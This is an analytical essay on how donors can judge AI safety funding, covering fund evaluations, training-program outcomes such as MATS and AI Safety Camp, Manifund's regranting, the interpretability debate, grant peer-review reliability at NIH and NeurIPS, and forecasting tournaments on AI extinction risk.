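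### Evaluating funds instead of grants

Donors who can't assess individual grants can ask whether a fund makes decisions well. In 2023, Giving What We Can, a nonprofit that advises donors, evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund and a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, and recommended both. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* reports that the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants and a good basic process but kept inadequate records of its reasoning and responded too slowly.

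The evaluators spent about ten working days on each organization, including planning and correspondence. *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) drew on internal documents and the reasoning behind a selection of grants. Townsend could follow the case for one technical grant and found no serious gaps, but he had to trust Longview and its advisors on most of the key facts.

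Townsend was able to check the results of one older grant against Longview's written forecasts. Public information showed that the grantee had done at least as well as predicted. Longview told him that it now checks its forecasts only when it renews a grant. If it mostly renews grants that went well, it will mostly check forecasts that came true, and its judgment will look better than it is.

Townsend disclosed that Giving What We Can also had a conflict of interest, because it had started the Longview fund in 2022 and written the fund's public reports. Giving What We Can could not tell which of the two funds did more good per dollar, and it recommended both partly because it knew of no clearly better alternative.

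Both funds were closing by 2026. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements to evaluate, but only one, a nuclear weapons policy fund, was available and ready. Giving What We Can plans to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027. Donors who want an AI safety fund that has been evaluated therefore have less guidance than they did in 2023, although there is far more money to give away.

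### Jobs, papers and surveys

Many AI safety grants pay to train people. MATS, for example, places about 120 fellows at a time with experienced mentors. Training programs usually judge themselves by their alumni's jobs, publications and survey answers about what influenced them.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* is a 2026 audit of 17 programs by an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety. None of the programs had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave the full cost of each success. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, advertised that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months but did not define the term.

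A training program adds a researcher to the field only if that person would not have found a job in it without the program and the employer would not have hired someone equally good instead. Suppose 60 alumni get jobs in AI safety. If half would have done so without the program, 30 remain. If employers would have filled two-thirds of those 30 jobs with equally good people, the program has added 10 researchers to the field. None of the 17 programs had published anything on whether employers would have found someone else.

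MATS publishes more than most of these programs. According to Longterm Wiki, 72 alumni responded to an early survey (46% of those asked), and 78% of the respondents were working on alignment. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were.

MATS also asked alumni about their papers. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 10% said the program had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 8% said it had made the paper much better. MATS also reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, so someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that MATS was necessary counts the same as someone who is nearly sure. About 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend,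 and people that motivated might well have entered the field some other way.

A newer survey of MATS alumni, from 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS's table shows that 83% to 100% of respondents in each recent cohort worked at AI safety organizations, but the text beside it gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. The table also lists 94% of the latest cohort at AI safety organizations and 100% at leading AI companies, so the categories must overlap. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to reply and treats the results as an upper bound.

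When MATS asked how the program had helped, 32 people chose better research or technical skills, 30 chose a stronger résumé, 24 chose professional connections and 21 chose a reference from a mentor. Better skills make a person more useful, but a résumé or a reference may only help one qualified applicant get a job ahead of another, unless it also helps the employer choose better.

### Comparing fellows with applicants who just missed

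*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* proposes comparing people who barely got into a program with people who barely missed. The two groups should be similar in ability and motivation, so any later difference between them is probably due to the program. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, and its mentors ranked those who reached the final stage. MATS could therefore compare the last people to receive offers with the first people on the waiting lists.

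If 60% of fellows who were narrowly accepted work in AI safety eighteen months later, compared with 45% of applicants who were narrowly rejected, the program's effect on them would be 15 percentage points. That is a quarter of the effect one might infer from the fellows' 60% alone. With 60 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −3 to +33 points, so a single cohort would be too small to show whether the program helped. With 240 in each group, it would run from about 6 to 24 points. Most programs would therefore need to combine their data.

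Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, including some who would have entered the field eventually. He thought outside evaluators might not know enough about AI safety, and said that Coefficient Giving had studied MATS in detail without publishing the results. He also opposed admitting applicants at random, because it could give the best mentors weaker fellows when very powerful AI may be only a few years away.

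Comparing admitted applicants with those who narrowly missed admission would not change who gets a place, so the objection to random admission does not apply. The comparison could also measure how soon people start work, which would test the goal Kidd describes. But it would not capture rare, very large successes. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, would not exist without MATS. He knows his own history better than any evaluator, but he can't know whether someone else would have founded a similar organization.

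### What AI Safety Camp's study found

AI Safety Camp, which runs short research projects for newcomers, commissioned an outside study of its results. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) traced the publications of 101 people who had attended three online camps. Not counting camp projects, 21 of them had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before. Holton and Yagudin then excluded those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

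Holton and Yagudin also surveyed alumni of all the camps. Of the 24 who replied, four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. That is 17% of respondents, or 1.6% of the 249 people surveyed if the camp was pivotal for none of those who didn't reply. Holton and Yagudin estimated the share at 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence. A camp for 100 people costs $60,000 to $300,000, and they put the cost of each new researcher at roughly $12,000 to $30,000.

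The eight career changes are weak evidence of the camp's effect. People who apply to an AI safety camp are already interested in the subject, and some would have published within a few years anyway. If four of the eight would have done so, the cost per researcher doubles. At the 1.6% rate from the survey, the cost per researcher would be $37,500 to $187,500. Holton and Yagudin also could not judge the quality of the new researchers' work, which matters more than their number if a few people produce most of the value.

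Both directors of Arb Research, which carried out the study, had attended the camp, and one was among the alumni who called it pivotal. But the camp published the whole study, including the least favorable estimate. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found no other program that had published an outside assessment in full. Kidd suggested that the camp had commissioned the study because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programs had less reason to commission one.

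### Manifund's list of successes

Manifund, a charitable funding platform, gives budgets to individuals called regrantors, who choose AI safety projects to support. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million. In a 2026 appeal for donations, Manifund reviewed six successes, which had received about a seventh of that money. It argued that a few successes can prove the program's value because giving is hits-based, meaning that a small number of grants produce most of the benefit.

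Its main example is Timaeus, which studies how structure develops inside neural networks during training. Manifund's regrantors gave Timaeus's founders $143,000 in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the organization that received Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant. Manifund calculated that if its grant had been an investment, the stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had budgeted for all its regranting.

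The argument is sound in principle. If one grant did more good than the whole program cost, the program was worth running even if every other grant achieved nothing, as long as none did serious harm. Manifund would not need to review the other grants to show that the program was worthwhile.

Coefficient Giving has agreed to spend the $7.6 million on future work, but it does not yet know whether that work will succeed. Manifund also did not adjust the figure for what would have happened without its grant. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, an earlier review for Manifund, Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, though Manifund's money let it start months sooner.

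If Timaeus had a 60% chance of reaching the same position without Manifund, the stake would be worth about $3 million by Manifund's method. That would still be 21 times the original grant, but it would no longer cover the program's whole cost.

A list of successes also can't show that the regrantors choose well. If any new AI safety project has a 3% chance of becoming prominent, an average of six out of 201 randomly picked projects would become prominent. Manifund chose its examples with help from an AI model, which ranked all of Manifund's past grants in hindsight. An outsider could learn more by examining 30 of the 331 grants at random, or by comparing the funded projects with similar ones that the regrantors turned down.

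Reviewing rejected projects might also reveal a funder's worst mistakes. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, asked about a 2022 program financed by FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed in a fraud. Austin Chen of Manifund answered that the program's major errors were things it failed to do. A review of the grants it made would miss those errors. Young wanted stronger conflict-of-interest rules and funding for journalists to investigate funders.

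### Whether interpretability research was worth it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network works internally. Researchers have published on it for years but still disagree about whether the money and effort were well spent.

In December 2025 a leading team at Google DeepMind gave up its goal of reverse-engineering neural networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team would work directly on problems that matter for safety and measure its progress by experiment. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described using proxy tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

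The dispute sharpened in May 2026, when Braun (2026) thanked researchers who had pursued ambitious ideas that did not work out, in a post on *Dan Braun's Shortform*. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that mechanistic interpretability was "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall", because its researchers could have done something more useful. He also thought that the ambitious spirit of interpretability work had made the research worse. Redwood works on a different approach to AI safety, so Shlegeris may rate alternatives to interpretability more highly than others would.

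Shlegeris's claim is about what interpretability researchers would otherwise have done, so a list of their papers or discoveries cannot settle whether the research was a good use of talent. Suppose the research was worth 10 units of safety. Funding it was a net loss of 5 units if the same people would otherwise have produced 15, and a net gain of 5 if they would have produced 5.

The research may also pay off later. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* applies Goodhart's law to the DeepMind team's new approach, arguing that researchers who pursue both understanding and better scores on practical tasks will end up pursuing the scores. A contributor to an earlier discussion, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, thought some money should go to very speculative research even when nobody can explain how it will help. On that view, a failure does not show that the funding was a mistake,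 as with any hits-based grant.

Manifund counts its grants to Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom among its six successes because their tools are widely used in mechanistic interpretability. If Shlegeris is right, this wide use could instead mean that the grants drew more people into the wrong research.

### Paying for results afterward

Retroactive funding pays people for results they have already achieved. A funder announces that it will reward valuable work, and researchers or their investors cover the costs until the reward is paid. If a project has a 10% chance of producing something for which the funder would pay $1 million, an investor might invest up to $100,000, or less to allow for risk and delay. The funder has to judge only what a project achieved, and the investors bear the cost of failures.

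The interpretability dispute shows why AI alignment research is hard to assess. A funder can see a finished paper or a popular tool, but must still guess how much either one reduced the risk. Rewarding papers or popularity would run into Goodhart's law. If the funder waits until the value is clear, a catastrophe could come first. Investors lose only their money if a project does harm, so they may back dangerous projects that have a small chance of a large reward.

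Trials have not resolved these objections. In 2015 Paul Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace ran a small experiment, the Impact Purchase, in which they paid for work that people had already completed. Since 2021 Optimism, a cryptocurrency project, has paid for past work on open-source software, with selected members voting on the awards. Both showed that a funder can put a price on finished work, but neither had a comparison group to show whether the prospect of payment led to better work.

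Retroactive funding remains rare in AI safety. Manifund's list of 146 grants for its 2025 program labels only one "retroactive", a grant of about $1,000 to a researcher who had presented a poster at a workshop.

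## How reliable expert panels and forecasts are where they can be checked

Nobody can yet check whether Open Philanthropy's panel was right about MIRI, but researchers can test the expert panels that decide which medical research to fund and which computer science papers to publish. They can give the same application or paper to several experts and see whether the experts agree. They can also wait a few years and see whether the work that scored best produced the best results.

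Reviewers' judgments need to be tested for both agreement and accuracy. If reviewers disagree strongly, a decision depends on who happened to read the application, but reviewers who agree may still all be wrong.

### Agreement on grant applications

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, about three scientists usually score each application, and a larger panel then discusses the more promising ones. In an experiment that copied this process, 43 reviewers scored 25 real applications and showed no agreement about their quality. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

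Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called inter-rater reliability:

r = A ÷ (A + E)

Here A is the variance in applications' underlying quality, as reviewers on average see it, and E is the variance among reviewers' scores for the same application. The value of r is 1 if reviewers always agree and 0 if their scores are unrelated to which application they are reading.

Averaging several reviews cancels out some of the disagreement. The reliability of the average of n reviews is

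n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If a single review has a reliability (r) of 0.25, the average of four has a reliability of 0.57, and it takes nine to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability.

Reliability at real funders is close to that in this example. For *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The funders used three to five reviewers per application on average, but would have needed 8 to 14 to reach a reliability of 0.75.

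Training reviewers to be less harsh or lenient would do little to reduce disagreement, since Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that removing these tendencies entirely would lower it by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. Reviewers whom the funders chose for their specialist knowledge disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, perhaps because they noticed more to argue about or received harder applications.

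Discussion makes reviewers agree, but mainly with others on their own panel. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) presents results from mock NIH panels. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha was 0.08 for the reviewers' first scores. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within panels, which is a fair degree of consensus. Between panels it was −0.05, so a different panel would have reached a different consensus.

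A funder that collects scores before the experts meet, or asks two separate panels, can see how much they really agree.

### Restriction of range

Reviewers of the NIH applications showed no agreement partly because all 25 applications had already won funding, so they were probably all good. Reviewers who can easily tell a good application from a bad one may still disagree about which of two good ones is better.

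Reliability is A ÷ (A + E), where A is the variation in quality between applications and E is the variation caused by reviewers disagreeing. Suppose A is 1 and E is 2 across all applications, which gives a reliability of 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33. Quality varies much less among the funded applications, so A might be only 0.1. If reviewers disagree as much as before, reliability falls to 0.1 ÷ 2.1, or about 0.05, although the reviewers are no worse at their job. Statisticians call this problem restriction of range.

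In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee analyzed 72 applications to a biomedical program, each scored by three reviewers. Reliability was 0.37 across all 72, but low and sometimes exactly zero when they considered only small groups of the best applications. The same calculation on a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications gives 0.34 for a single review and 0.61 for the average of three.

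Restriction of range does not fully explain why reviewers agree so little. In another experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH applications, half of which had failed to win funding, and agreement was still low.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top ones. The low agreement on top applications is a problem for a funder with money for only one application in ten, because it has to choose among the best. Some of the gap between poorer and top applications would exist even with random scores, since two reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same one.

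### The NeurIPS experiments

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested its reviewers in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of the submitted papers each time to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited the first experiment, which they had run, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

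| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers sent to two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About 50% | 51% |

These papers covered the full range of quality, so restriction of range does not explain the disagreement. The committees did better than chance, but about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run its review again. The 2021 disagreement rate is also slightly too low, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the rate is 27%.

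The committees had the most trouble identifying exceptional work. In 2021 one committee recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentations and the other recommended 25. Only three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. The organizers were partly looking for papers of broad interest, which is a matter of taste, but the result is still discouraging for hits-based giving.

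Part of the problem may be that research has no single quality to measure. When the 2021 organizers asked co-authors to rank papers they had written together, the co-authors disagreed about a third of the time.

Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether the 2014 scores predicted how often other researchers cited the papers over the next seven years. Among accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.22 among the rejected papers they could trace. They concluded that reviewers were better at recognizing weak papers than strong ones. Even so, one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

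They warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. Two committees that judged papers only by counting their references would agree perfectly and choose badly. Similarly, if a funder used one AI model to score every application and got the same scores each time, that would not show that the scores reflect the quality of the research.

Inconsistent mistakes may even be better than consistent ones. An unusual paper that committees reject half the time has a good chance at the next conference, but it will never be published if every committee shares the same prejudice against it. By this reasoning, a research field benefits from having several funders that decide independently.

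### Whether scores predict results

The best evidence that panels can predict results comes from a study of 137,215 research grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Two economists linked each grant's review score to the papers, citations and patents that followed. NIH expresses scores as percentiles where lower is better, so an application at the 5th percentile scored better than 95% of the others.

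Proposals that reviewers scored about 10 percentile points worse produced 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. These differences remained after economists adjusted for the field, the year and the applicant's previous record, so reviewers had noticed something in the proposals that a list of past papers would not show, and were not just rewarding famous scientists. Reviewers were also fairly good at spotting potential hits, as the same difference in scores was associated with 22% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1%.

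*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the same data and found the scores much less predictive. It included only the 102,740 grants that scored at the 20th percentile or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, the score accounted for only about 1% of the variation in citations.

Another measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a grant drawn at random from the more cited half had a better review score than one drawn at random from the less cited half. The AUC was 54%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

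Both analyses can be right. In Fang and colleagues' data, grants with scores 10 points worse received about 96 fewer citations on average, a large difference given that the average NIH grant in the full data set produced 291. But grants with the same score typically differed by about 600 citations. Following the scores will therefore get noticeably more citations for an agency that funds thousands of grants, but it will help very little in deciding between two good applications.

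Here too, scores look less useful when only high-scoring applications are compared, an effect called restriction of range. Suppose the correlation between scores and later results is 0.5 across all applications, and both follow a bell curve. Among the best-scoring fifth, the correlation would be only about 0.26, and scores would account for 7% of the variation in results, compared with 25% across all applications.

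Researchers can't easily avoid the problem by including rejected applications. A rejected project may achieve little because it had no money, which would make the reviewers look right even if they were wrong.

Citations are an imperfect measure of research quality, especially for work meant to prevent a disaster. A proof that a popular safety method cannot work might be very valuable but get few citations. The NIH results show only that experts can predict, to some degree, a measurable kind of success in a field where thousands of earlier projects have succeeded or failed.

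### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can recognize good applications but can't rank them, a funder could ask them only to remove the weak ones, then choose among the rest by lottery. Fang and colleagues proposed a lottery among the top 20% of NIH applications and noted that the Health Research Council of New Zealand already used one for its Explorer Grants.

A lottery would save reviewers' time but would discard the little information the scores contain. Suppose NIH can fund half of the applications in the top 20%. The average percentile of the funded grants would be 5 if it chose the best half and 10 if it drew lots. According to the economists' adjusted estimate, a grant receives about 1.6% fewer citations for each additional percentile point, so grants chosen by lottery would receive about 8% fewer. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much time the lottery saves and whether reviewers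 have biases that it would remove.

More importantly for evaluating a funder, lotteries also give a direct estimate of what would have happened without the grants. The winners and losers differ only by luck, so any later difference between the groups is due to the grants or to chance. An AI safety funder with 40 equally promising applicants and money for 20 could use a lottery to learn whether its grants lead people to do more research, though not whether that research makes AI safer.

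A lottery makes less sense when reviewers can tell which applicants are stronger, or when one project is much larger than the rest, since few donors would want to award a $160 million grant by chance.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Funders also have to judge how likely a catastrophe is. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to collect such estimates. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October. About half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and most of the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future.

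*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed their reasons in separate online groups of experts and superforecasters. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone could debate again and change their forecasts.

The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They could not do the same for human extinction by 2100, because the answer is decades away and, if humans did go extinct, nobody would be alive to collect a prize. So they also rewarded participants for giving reasons that helped others make better forecasts.

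The two groups remained far apart on the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters put it at 0.38% and experts at 3%, according to Longterm Wiki.

That gap is large enough to change a funding decision. The middle guess for Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution used a 10% chance of catastrophe, which put the grant comfortably above the funder's target. With the same guesses about the research, the grant would reach three-quarters of the target using the experts' 3%, and about a tenth using the superforecasters' 0.38%.

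There are reasons to doubt both the experts and the superforecasters. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to become experts on its dangers, and some of these experts depend on the field for their income, as Japan's earthquake scientists did. Superforecasters have less reason to exaggerate, but they earned their reputations on questions about the next few months or years.

### What the 2025 follow-up found

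By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, so the institute could check who had been right. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters had done so more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
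| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to a single event than to four independent ones. Each was only two to four times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If the results had been independent, the four together would have been about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts, which would have been strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

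Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, superforecasters had expected less change than the experts, so they were more accurate only where progress was slow.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, for the same reason that averaging several grant reviews does.

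The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and how worried they were about the long-term risks. It had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose views about extinction to trust.

This is weak evidence that no link exists. Thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and most participants were already skilled, so the narrow range of skill could hide a real link. But a funder still has no good way to choose between 0.38% and 3%.

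### Why short-term accuracy may not carry over

Forecasters can often score well on short-term questions by predicting little change. The "no change" rule did well in the tournament partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly. Similarly, a forecaster who always predicted that no disaster would happen would have a good record until one occurred.

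Forecasters also get little practice at telling small probabilities apart. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If AI causes no extinction by 2100, a forecast of 0.38% will score 0.00001 and a forecast of 3% will score 0.0009. The difference between the two groups' scores on the MATH question was more than 200 times as large. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about rare disasters and still have an excellent average score.

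Waiting until 2100 won't settle whose estimate is right either, because humanity's survival to that date is only 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate as under the experts'.

Forecasting extinction also requires different knowledge from forecasting next year's AI test scores, which people can do by extending a trend. Forecasters have to judge whether AI systems will become much more capable than people, whether those systems will have harmful goals, and whether anyone can stop them. They have no past cases from which to learn how often each step happens.

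Researchers can get around this by looking for earlier events that the two sides predict differently. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more sharply. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Like counting close calls at nuclear reactors, this method assumes that the early events are connected to the disaster.

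More of the original tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts will again have been closer on the speed of AI progress, but they could still be wrong about whether it leads to extinction.
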